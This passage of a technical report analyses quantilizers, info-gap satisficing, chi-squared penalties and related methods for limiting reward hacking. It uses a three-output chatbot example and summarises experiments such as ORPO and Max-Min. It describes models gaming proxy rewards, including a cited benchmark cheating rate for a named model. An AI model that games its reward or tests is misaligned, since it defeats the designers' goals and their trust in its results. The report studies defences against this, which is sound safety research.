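### Robust satisficing with this error set

MIRI describes quantilization as a way to formalise satisficing, although a quantilizer uses a fraction q rather than an acceptable level τ. The two are closely connected. The following derivation is unpublished and combines Taylor's result with the definitions of robustness and fragility.

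The info-gap robustness of a policy is [ J(π; R̂) − τ ] / W(π). Write x⁺ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then for any policy,

J(π; R̂) − τ = Σ π(a) · [ R̂(a) − τ ] ≤ Σ π(a) · [ R̂(a) − τ ]⁺ ≤ W(π) · Σ π_ref(a) · [ R̂(a) − τ ]⁺

The first inequality drops the actions that score below τ, and the second uses the fact that π(a) is never more than W(π) · π_ref(a). Dividing by W(π) shows that no policy can have a robustness above

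E_ref[ (R̂ − τ)⁺ ]

which is the reference policy's expected excess over the target. One policy achieves exactly this. It samples from the reference policy's actions on the condition that the proxy score is at least τ, so it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of ordinary actions that reach the target.

This policy is easy to run. The system draws actions from the reference policy one at a time and takes the first that scores at least τ. Simon described human satisficing in much the same way, but plain satisficing lets a system choose any acceptable policy. The protection here comes from requiring the system to take acceptable actions in the proportions in which they ordinarily occur.

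The fragility rule instead minimises W(π) among policies whose average score is at least τ. Taylor's optimality result shows that this selects the quantilizer with the largest q that still has a mean score of τ, and its fragility is 1/q. Its individual actions need not score exactly τ, unlike those of an agent that aims at an exact value every time. Because it keeps some actions that score below τ, it stays closer to the reference policy than the info-gap choice. If the reference policy already averages τ or more, the rule selects the reference policy itself.

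### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of proxy gaming that can test these rules. A chatbot has three possible outputs, labelled here as good, fair and hack. The true reward is the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward. The hack has the maximum amount of that feature.

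| Output | Reference probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy looks useful on ordinary outputs, where it is positively correlated with acceptability, but it scores the worst output highest. Gans calculates the results for the reference policy and for maximising the proxy. The other rows follow from the derivation above.

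| Rule | Good | Fair | Hack | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| Maximise the proxy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |
| Info-gap, τ = 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 4% | **0.880** |
| Fragility, τ = 0.6 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 0.839 |
| Info-gap, τ = 0.63 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 |
| Fragility, τ = 0.63 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.650 |

At τ = 0.6, the good output and the hack both pass, and the good output is more than 24 times as common. Info-gap therefore does much better than either maximising or imitating. At τ = 0.63, only the hack passes, so info-gap does exactly what a maximiser does. The fragility rule is less sensitive to the change in τ, but at the higher target it also does worse than the reference policy.

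Designers who knew even roughly how large the hidden cost was would see from the robustness figures that a target of τ = 0.63 was unsafe. At τ = 0.6, robustness is 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0106. The proxy overrates only the hack, by 0.24, so the actual average hidden cost is 0.02 × 0.24 = 0.0048. This is within the robustness, so the guarantee holds. At τ = 0.63, robustness falls to 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, far below the actual hidden cost.

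Two common methods do slightly worse here even at their best settings. One is training with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. By Gans's formula, the best penalty weight β in the example is about 0.034, which gives an acceptability of 0.862. If β is below about 0.008, training makes the chatbot worse than it was before.

In best-of-N, the system draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Acceptability peaks at 0.844 with N = 4, drops below the reference policy's level from N = 19, and is 0.466 at N = 100. It falls because a large sample is likely to include a hack. Taking the first output that scores at least 0.6 instead requires about two draws on average, and extra computing power doesn't change the result.

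*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true reward can change as selection on the proxy gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In Gans's example, the true reward under best-of-N rises and then falls. The paper recommends stopping at the turning point and develops hedging methods that balance the proxy against closeness to the reference policy. But the proxy score keeps rising past the turning point, so finding that point requires some evidence about the true reward.

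### When the hack's score is inflated further

The hack scores 0.64, only slightly more than the good output. Suppose a flaw in the scoring raises the hack's score to 10 and nothing else changes.

| Hack's score | Target τ | Info-gap choice | Robustness | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.6 | 96% good, 4% hack | 0.0106 | 0.880 |
| 0.64 | 0.63 | Hack | 0.0002 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 96% good, 4% hack | 0.1978 | 0.880 |
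| 10 | 0.63 | Hack | 0.1874 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 5 | Hack | 0.1000 | 0.400 |

At τ = 0.63, robustness is now more than 900 times as high, although the policy is the same hack with the same true value. Even a target of 5 looks about nine times as robust as the target of 0.6 did before. Robustness includes the excess of every acceptable action, so one rare action with a high enough score can make any target look safe. The flaw that designers are trying to guard against could therefore mislead them if they follow Ben-Haim's advice to adjust the target after looking at the robustness curve.

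The guarantee is still correct, because the hidden cost has also grown, to 0.02 × 9.6 = 0.192, just above the robustness of 0.1874 at τ = 0.63. But the designers would have to know that the hidden cost had grown by a factor of 40.

With the target fixed at 0.6, the chosen policy doesn't change, because the choice depends only on whether an output's score reaches the target. A quantilizer with a fixed q is also unaffected, since it uses only the ranking. The fragility rule becomes more cautious. The inflated score raises the reference policy's average to 0.739, above both 0.6 and 0.63, so the rule selects the reference policy, with an acceptability of 0.743.

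*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, grouping a reward model's scores into a few discrete levels. It forms the groups by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off to see how uncertain the scores are. Training on the coarser scores led to less reward hacking and better policies than using the original ones. In Gans's example, if 0.62 and 0.64 fell into the same group, a maximiser that chose between tied outputs in their ordinary proportions would reach 0.880, the same as info-gap at τ = 0.6. But a hack that scored 10 would presumably get its own group, and the maximiser would choose it.

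### A small change in the error set

Info-gap's indifference to the size of the hack's score depends on limiting the average hidden cost. Suppose the designers instead limit the average *squared* cost to α². This may seem like a technical detail, since statisticians often measure errors this way. The worst loss is then α times the square root of E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ], and the most robust policy weights each ordinary action by its excess over the target:

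π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · [ R̂(a) − τ ]⁺

With the original scores and τ = 0.6, this policy chooses the hack 7.5% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.862. When the hack's score rises to 10 and the target and rule stay the same, the policy chooses the hack 95% of the time and its acceptability falls to 0.425.

A limit on squared errors rules out very large errors on rare actions. An action with a probability of 0.02 could hide an error of 50α under the original limit, but only about 7α under the squared one. Designers who use the squared limit are in effect assuming that an extreme score is more likely to be deserved.

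Even so, drawing more answers can do a lot of damage under the squared limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, the shortfall of best-of-N can be at least about ε√N/6. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises this figure tenfold. The square root appears because an answer with a probability of about 1/N can have an error of about ε√N, and N draws are likely to include it.

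### What the designers need to know

An error scale calibrated on ordinary answers is a poor guide to the errors on hacked ones. The average-cost error set largely avoids this, because it requires only the average cost on ordinary behaviour, and the worst-case calculation already places the cost where it would do most harm. Experts could estimate that average by grading a sample of the reference policy's answers.

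A sample can still miss very rare, very large losses. If 1,000 ordinary answers include no disaster, the designers can be 95% confident only that disasters occur in less than about 0.3% of answers. If each disaster loses 1,000 points, the average hidden loss could be as high as about 3 points per answer.

The assumption that the proxy only overrates actions also matters. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) studies cases where the designers know only the average net error, so underrating some actions can hide the overrating of others. If the proxy never underrates an action by more than b, a quantilizer still has a guarantee, but it is weaker by (1/q − 1) · b. Repeating the info-gap derivation with this guarantee lowers the passing score from τ to τ − b, provided that some policy can still guarantee τ. The designers should therefore accept a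 larger share of ordinary actions when b is larger.

If there is no limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action, there is no longer a passing score, and Carey proves that only the reference policy has any guarantee. Carey also considers designers who can limit how much the proxy overrates any action but not how much it underrates one. Their best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the reference policy, never from a policy in between.

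The reference policy also has to be trustworthy. If a share h of its behaviour is hacks, and the hacks have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q ≤ h chooses only hacks. An agent that hacks as often as those in BaitBench would be useless as its own reference policy. Even at the 11.2% rate that CheatBench found for Claude Opus 5.5, the top 10% of runs could all be cheating. Human demonstrations or a model from before reinforcement learning may be safer, but are likely to be less capable.

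Taylor identified two more limits. Quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because a large expected harm can become ten times larger. They also behave poorly over repeated decisions. A system that samples from the top half of ordinary actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as it would ordinarily be. Ranking complete plans avoids this multiplication but requires many complete plans to choose from.

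### Tests of quantilizers

Everitt and colleagues propose a quantilizing agent that explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. This is the info-gap choice when the target is δ and the reference policy picks states uniformly.

They assume that at most a fraction f of the states is corrupt and that good states are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states has a true reward of δ or more. Corrupt states then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of those that pass, and the average true reward is at least

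δ · [ 1 − f / (1 − δ) ]

With a higher δ, the honest states that pass have higher true rewards, but fewer of them pass, so corrupt states form a larger share. The best threshold is 1 − √f. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this threshold is 0.968 and the average true reward is at least 0.938. At a threshold of 0.999, the guaranteed average is zero, because every state that passes could be corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The second column gives the value expected from the definition if the agent picks each passing tile equally often.

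| Goal tiles | Expected for the quantilizer | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.009 |

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better when there were two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, its results depended heavily on the threshold, even though all three thresholds admit exactly the same tiles. Everitt and colleagues don't explain these differences, which are too large to be chance. Results also varied widely between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it, so a good average gives little assurance to designers who deploy only one system.

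They also show that the options have to be distinct. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and a hundred others lead to the same corrupt state. Sampling among actions would nearly always end in the corrupt state, while sampling among states would do so half the time. A hack that a system can carry out in many slightly different ways therefore gets too much of the reference policy's probability.

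Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training networks to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and a maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and a maximiser fell over. In Video Pinball, a maximiser scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey assumed the designer would dislike.

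The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer that used the top 1% was also clearly better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the worse results, since the top 10% of the 380 pinball games is only 38 games.

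The evidence from language models concerns related methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-N by penalising unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network on typical answers, and a large prediction error on a new answer marks it as unfamiliar. In this report's terms, the penalty is an error weight estimated from data, and subtracting a fixed multiple of it from the proxy reward is maximin at a fixed horizon.

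The experiments drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The penalty resisted reward hacking better than three other ways of softening the selection, including one that penalises the squared ratio π/π_ref. For most values of N, a mixture of the reward score and the penalty did better than either alone. Combining the penalty with the other methods was about as stable as using it alone. None of the methods compared takes the first answer that reaches a fixed score, so the experiments don't directly test the info-gap choice.

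## Proxies known only to correlate with the true reward

Experts can grade a sample of ordinary answers to estimate how much the proxy overrates such answers on average, and to check whether answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better. Designers can build an error set from that correlation alone, and the size of the set then depends on a number they can estimate from data.

### Hacking as a broken correlation

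*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines R̂ as a proxy for the true reward R* if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

Under this definition, a reward function that is the opposite of the true one isn't a proxy, so the bad result of maximising it isn't a hack. A mediocre result isn't a hack either, as long as it is no worse than what the designers already had. The definition also allows the proxy to be very wrong in states the reference policy rarely visits.

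One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to keep everyone moving. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two rewards are correlated under ordinary human driving. But cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

A high correlation alone gives little protection. In Gans's example with good, fair and hacked outputs, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability on ordinary outputs, yet maximising the proxy produces only hacked outputs.

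### How far a policy strays

The *occupancy measure* of a policy, μ_π(s, a), is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in situation s, with later steps discounted. If returns are averaged per step, a policy's return is the average reward over its occupancy measure.

The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far this differs from the occupancy measure of the reference policy:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a) · [ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) ] − 1

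The ratio in brackets is the policy's probability of giving an output divided by the reference policy's probability of giving it. A policy that copies the reference policy has χ² = 0. One that always gives Gans's hack, which makes up 2% of the reference policy's outputs, has χ² = 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, so χ = 7.

Let p be the policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

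true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ p − √(1 − r²) · χ ]

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. The proof is short. Part of the proxy has nothing to do with the true reward, and on ordinary behaviour that part has a variance of 1 − r². A policy at distance χ can raise its average by at most √(1 − r²) · χ. Whatever remains of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) maximises the proxy return minus σ√(1 − r²) · χ, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is therefore larger when the correlation r is weaker.

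One difference between ORPO and the usual KL penalty on a chatbot's answers is that ORPO uses a χ² penalty, which is much larger for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy does something 10,000 times as often as the reference policy, the KL penalty for each occurrence is about 9 and the χ² penalty is about 10,000.

Second, ORPO compares where the policies spend their time, not just which actions they choose in each situation. Small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which a system can leave a good state for a bad one it can't escape. Raising the chance of leaving from 1% to 2% per step hardly changes the system's actions, but with γ = 0.99 it cuts the time in the good state by about a third. They use such examples to prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement. The distinction disappears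 for a chatbot that answers one question, but they expect it to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

They tested ORPO in five environments. In addition to the traffic simulator, these were:

- a pandemic simulator, where the system sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits their political cost
- a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy gives priority to spending less on insulin
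- a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered
- a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, including for negative numbers.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO (χ²) |
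|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | **−1.15** |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | **−11.17** |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | **−47.6** |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | **9.17** |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | **16.94** |

In every experiment, training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking, and ORPO beat the reference policy. For glucose, ORPO came close to a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. χ² wasn't always the better measure, since a KL penalty on the states visited did best in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24.

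These results also use the penalty strength that worked best for each method on the true reward. Designers who can't observe the true reward can't choose the penalty this way.

### The worst reward with a given correlation

ORPO maximises a lower bound that is usually too pessimistic. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. Their error set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy on ordinary behaviour, together with a fixed mean and standard deviation there. (The choice of mean and standard deviation doesn't affect which policy is best.)

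An adversary picks the reward in this set that is worst for the policy. Let L be the ratio μ_π/μ_ref and Z the proxy score, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on ordinary behaviour. With the true reward on the same scale, the adversary's choice simplifies to

R(s, a) = r · Z − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − p·Z) / √(χ² − p²)

The first term is the part of the proxy that the correlation protects. The second punishes whatever the policy does unusually often, beyond what a simple preference for high proxy scores would explain. The policy's average reward is then

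worst-case gain = r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

Their method, Max-Min, trains a policy to maximise this worst-case gain. In Gans's example, a policy that always gives the hack has p = 1.25 and χ = 7, so at r = 0.88 its worst-case gain is −2.19. Its actual gain is the same, as acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.400, or 2.19 standard deviations. The two match because, with three outputs, only two reward functions have the required correlation, and the true one is worse for the hack.

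As with the limit on average hidden cost, a policy has no guarantee if it ever does something that the reference policy never does.

### What the training achieved

Like ORPO, Max-Min estimates L by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO trained this network too little and so missed some visits to unfamiliar states. They therefore compared Max-Min with both the original ORPO and a version that trains the discriminator fully.

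They used the same five environments, with one value of r for each. The next table gives the worst-case gain at that r, in standard deviations of the true reward.

| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO, full discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | **−268** |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | **−63** |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | **−1.7** |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.51 | **−1.09** | −1.37 |
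| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.84 | not tested | **−0.10** |

Max-Min has the best worst case in four of the five. But the reference policy scores exactly 0 on this scale, and every policy in the table has a worst case below that. An exact solution of the max-min problem could never score below 0, because the reference policy is always available as a candidate. The training therefore fell short of the max-min optimum, by a very wide margin in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

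The tomato scores leave out states that the reference policy never visited. Max-Min spent about 0.001% of its time in such states, and the better version of ORPO about 0.003%. Liu and colleagues count this in Max-Min's favour, but by their figures the difference would reverse the ranking only if an unseen state could be more than about 13,000 standard deviations worse than average. An outcome that bad might be possible in a power grid, where failure can be catastrophic, but it is implausible in the tomato task, where the harm is a dry tomato.

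The results under the actual true reward are much closer:

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, full discriminator | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | **−11.01** |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | **−48.2** |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | **9.10** | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | **16.51** | not tested | 16.32 |

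ORPO does best in three of the five environments. Max-Min does best in the other two, but its leads over the fully trained ORPO are too small to matter. But Max-Min beats the reference policy in all five, whereas ORPO hacks the pandemic simulator. On the chatbot, Max-Min also beats an ensemble of reward models, which scores 16.12.

These averages depend on the choice of r. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in every environment except the chatbot. Max-Min's true reward was below the reference policy's at seven of the nine values in traffic, six in the pandemic, six for glucose and four for tomatoes. By Laidlaw's definition, 23 of the 36 settings led to reward hacking. ORPO did slightly better on the matching grid, with 21 of 36, though that grid covered only a narrow range of penalties.

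Some of the worst results came at low r, where the policy should in theory be most cautious. At r = 0.1, an exact solution would stay very close to the reference policy unless an extremely safe improvement was available. Yet the glucose policy scored −169,300, compared with −79,700 for the reference policy. This suggests that the problem lies in the training, perhaps in the estimates of L, rather than in the formula.

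Liu and colleagues say they chose the r with the best worst-case score, which designers could do without seeing the true reward. For tomatoes, however, six other values had better worst-case scores than their choice of 0.4, which had the highest true reward and the fewest visits to unseen states. Comparing worst-case scores across values of r is also questionable, because a higher r means a smaller set of rewards to guard against.

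In a further test, they drew many possible true rewards at each level of correlation r. Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of r in the traffic and pandemic simulators, and the highest average at every r in the tomato environment. The reference policy had the lowest average throughout.

If the true reward is drawn evenly from all those with correlation r to the proxy, the positive and negative deviations cancel and the average gain is r·p, so a plain maximiser of the proxy would score best. The traffic and pandemic tests avoid this problem by drawing only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, but their results then depend on the list of features.

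A second version of the method, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers can name, with no negative weights. With the proxy's own features, its worst-case gain over the reference policy was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, so if the assumption held, it was guaranteed to beat that policy. When Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the features of the true reward, such as the political cost of lockdowns, the worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee failed because the designers' list omitted features of the true reward, and the proxy went wrong for the same reason.

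### From a worst case to a robustness curve

Max-Min fixes r and maximises the guaranteed gain, whereas robust satisficing would fix the gain and look for the policy that still achieves it at the lowest r. The derivation below is unpublished and starts from Liu and colleagues' formula.

Let the error set contain every reward whose correlation with the proxy is *at least* r, so that the sets are nested and a lower r means a larger set. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case is still the one at r itself. The natural acceptable level is "no worse than the reference policy", or a gain of zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for r gives

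lowest safe r = √(1 − p²/χ²)

ORPO's bound reaches zero at the same point, so the two methods classify the same policies as safe and differ only in how good or bad they rate the others. Among policies that depart from ordinary behaviour, the most robust has the highest p/χ, the proxy gain per unit of distance from that behaviour.

Suppose a bold policy has p = 1 and χ = 2, and a cautious one has p = 0.3 and χ = 0.35. The bold policy gains more than three times as much on the proxy, but its ratio p/χ is 0.5, so it is safe only if r is at least 0.87. The cautious policy has a ratio of 0.86 and is safe down to r = 0.52.

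The ratio p/χ is the correlation between the policy's changes to ordinary behaviour and the proxy score. The designers know that these changes correlate with the proxy and that the proxy correlates with the true reward, but it doesn't follow in general that the changes correlate with the true reward. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* explains that two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1. Here the condition is r² + p²/χ² > 1, which is the same threshold.

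An improvement is still possible below the threshold. *When is correlation transitive* shows that two positive correlations tend to produce a third when the variables are in some sense generic. But a policy found by searching for high proxy scores is not generic, so this result gives little reason to expect an improvement.

Higher targets give the rest of the robustness curve. If the designers require a gain of t, the policy is safe as long as the angle whose cosine is r is no larger than

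arccos(t/χ) − arccos(p/χ)

This angle serves as the horizon of uncertainty, since it is zero for a perfect proxy and grows as the correlation weakens. The curve has both properties Ben-Haim describes, trade-off and zeroing.

| Required gain t | Lowest safe r, bold policy | Lowest safe r, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | **0.52** |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | **0.74** |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | **0.92** | 0.97 |
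| 0.3 | **0.93** | 1.00 |

The curves cross at a target of about 0.2. As with policies A, B and C, a demanding target favours the policy that strays further. Max-Min also switches from the cautious policy to the bold one when r rises above 0.91.

The reference policy meets a target of exactly zero at every r, so following the rule literally would mean keeping that policy. The designers therefore need to require at least a slight improvement.

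Even then, a target close to zero gives designers little guidance on how far to move from the reference policy. If a system follows the cautious policy in a tenth of its runs and the reference policy in the rest, both p and χ fall to a tenth of their values, and the ratio stays at 0.86. The designers could first find the policy with the highest ratio, then move toward it as far as they are willing to risk.

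Liu and colleagues report enough figures to place a few trained policies on such a curve. Their best traffic policy has a worst-case gain of −2,795 at r = 0.1, −268 at r = 0.3, −82 at r = 0.5 and −22 at r = 0.9. The tomato policy trained at r = 0.4 comes closest to zero, with a worst-case gain of −0.05 at r = 0.9. So neither policy is guaranteed to match the reference policy, even when the correlation is 0.9.

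### Reweighting ordinary behaviour

For a single decision in a single situation, some policies reach the highest possible ratio, p/χ = 1. They are easy to describe:

π(a) = π_ref(a) · [ 1 + λ · Z(a) ]

Here Z(a) is the normalised proxy score as before, and λ is a positive number. Each action becomes more or less common in proportion to its score. Since Z averages zero on ordinary behaviour, the probabilities still add up to 1. A short calculation gives p = λ and χ = λ, and

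true gain = λ · r

in standard deviations of the true reward. This is an exact result, not a worst case. It is positive for *every* positive correlation, however weak, and the designers don't need to know r to use it.

Because no probability can be negative, λ can be at most 1/m if the lowest-scoring ordinary action is m standard deviations below the mean. A single answer that scores 10 standard deviations below the mean therefore limits λ to 0.1 and the gain to at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

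In Gans's example the limit is 0.98. At that value the policy gives the good output 96% of the time, the hack 4% and the fair output never, and its acceptability is 0.878. The info-gap choice at τ = 0.6 reached 0.880, but a slightly higher target would have ruined it, whereas every permitted λ improves on the reference policy.

Designers can exceed the limit if they set negative probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. The resulting policy belongs to the same family as the one derived from a limit on squared costs, which weights each ordinary action by its excess over a target. The loss of robustness can be small. With bell-shaped proxy scores and λ = 1, the policy has a proxy gain of p = 0.78 and is safe down to r = 0.24. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of the same scores has almost the same proxy gain, 0.80, but is safe only down to r = 0.60.

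#### Correlations between situations

The guarantee can fail when there are several situations, even if each involves only one decision. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but their bound can't certify any improvement. Their construction for r = 0.5 amounts to the following three cases, each making up a third of ordinary behaviour.

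| Case | Proxy | True reward, first possibility | True reward, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Situation 1, action 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Situation 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with both possible true rewards. If the first reward is the true one, the system should choose action 1 in the first situation, which also maximizes the proxy. If the second is the true one, it should choose action 2 in that situation. The proxy's correlation with the second reward comes entirely from the difference between the two situations, which the system can't change.

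A chatbot's reward model could easily have this problem. If it gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones, its scores will correlate with answer quality over a mixed set of questions, but it may still be unable to pick the better of two answers to the same question. The designers should therefore measure the correlation, and apply the reweighting, separately for each question.

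In a task with many steps, a system can't make one state more common without also visiting the states that lead to it, so a ratio of 1 may be out of reach. In a small environment with known transitions, the designers could find the best achievable ratio by minimising χ² subject to a small fixed proxy gain, which is a standard convex problem.

#### Estimating the correlation

Liu and colleagues suggest grading a sample of ordinary behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. If the sample correlation is 0.6, the usual 95% interval with 100 graded answers runs from 0.46 to 0.71, so the cautious policy, which needs a correlation of 0.52, isn't clearly safe. With 400 answers the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.66 and the cautious policy passes, but the bold policy fails at either sample size.

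That interval assumes well-behaved data, an assumption that hacks violate. Gans's proxy ranks the good and fair outputs perfectly, so a sample without hacks would show a correlation of 1. A sample of 100 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no hacks.

If a flaw raised the hack's score to 10, the correlation on ordinary outputs would be −0.26, and reweighting at the largest permitted λ would lower acceptability from 0.743 to 0.532. In most samples the experts would notice the hack, because an ordinary output with a very high score and a poor grade stands out. But if the hack were a thousand times rarer, they would almost certainly never see it.

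#### What has been tried

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy to maximise p/χ. In later work on reward shaping, Liu and colleagues again fix the error set and maximise the worst case. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether even plain thresholds reduce over-optimisation of a reward model.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* describes a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which is the closest to the reweighting policy. It draws answers from a language model and accepts or rejects them at random, so that the accepted answers approximately maximise the proxy reward minus a χ² penalty. The exact solution weights each ordinary answer by how far its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as above. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of draws increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't fall.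 The researchers chose the penalty strength themselves rather than using the one with the highest p/χ.

The same paper proves a limit on any method of this kind. Suppose a better policy exists at distance χ from the reference policy, with χ² at least 15, and the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is ε. Then there are cases in which every such method falls short of the better policy by at least ε√(1 + χ²)/4. So no such method can be guaranteed to match a policy that gives very good but very unusual answers unless the reward model is accurate.

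The advantage of χ² also depends on how designers measure success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which one answer beats another, instead of by average reward. A χ² penalty can have a much lower win rate than sampling from the top-scoring fraction of answers, because win rate depends only on the order of the scores and the χ² method also responds to their size.

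## How maximin and minimax regret treat a suspiciously high score

Maximin and minimax regret treat C, the suspected hack, differently, as they did the top scorer in the first payoff table. Suppose each score for A, B and C could be off by up to twice its error weight (α = 2), and one policy's true score can be at the top of its range while another's is at the bottom.

| Policy | Possible true returns | Lowest return | Largest regret |
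|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 7 | 3 | 37 |
| B | 4 to 12 | **4** | 36 |
| C | 0 to 40 | 0 | **12** |

Maximin picks B, which has the highest guaranteed value. Minimax regret picks C. If the designers deploy B, their largest regret is 36 points, which occurs when C is really worth 40 and B only 4. If they deploy C, their largest regret is 12 points, which occurs when C is worthless and B is worth 12. Designers who reject a suspected hack lose a lot of value if its score is genuine, and minimax regret includes all of that loss.

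### How much distrust it takes to drop the hack

One might expect a larger error weight on C to count against it. With only B and C to choose from, it makes no difference:

largest regret of B = [J(C; R̂) − J(B; R̂)] + α · [W(B) + W(C)]

largest regret of C = [J(B; R̂) − J(C; R̂)] + α · [W(B) + W(C)]

The last term is the same in both lines, so minimax regret picks the policy with the higher proxy score, whatever the weights and horizon. Distrusting C widens the range of its possible true returns equally in both directions, and the two effects cancel. If A is also available, C loses only once α passes 27, when its true return could be anywhere from −250 to 290. Randomising helps a little. At α = 2, the mixture with the smallest expected regret uses C 75% of the time and B 25%.

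If the proxy can only overstate the true return, as designers who suspect a hack usually believe, the top of each range is the proxy score. The lowest returns don't change, so maximin still stops selecting C at α = 1.5. The largest regrets become 15 + α for A, 12 + 2α for B and 10α − 12 for C (for α ≥ 1.2). All three equal 18 at α = 3, and above that A has the smallest. Minimax regret therefore selects C until its true return could be as low as −10, then switches straight to A.

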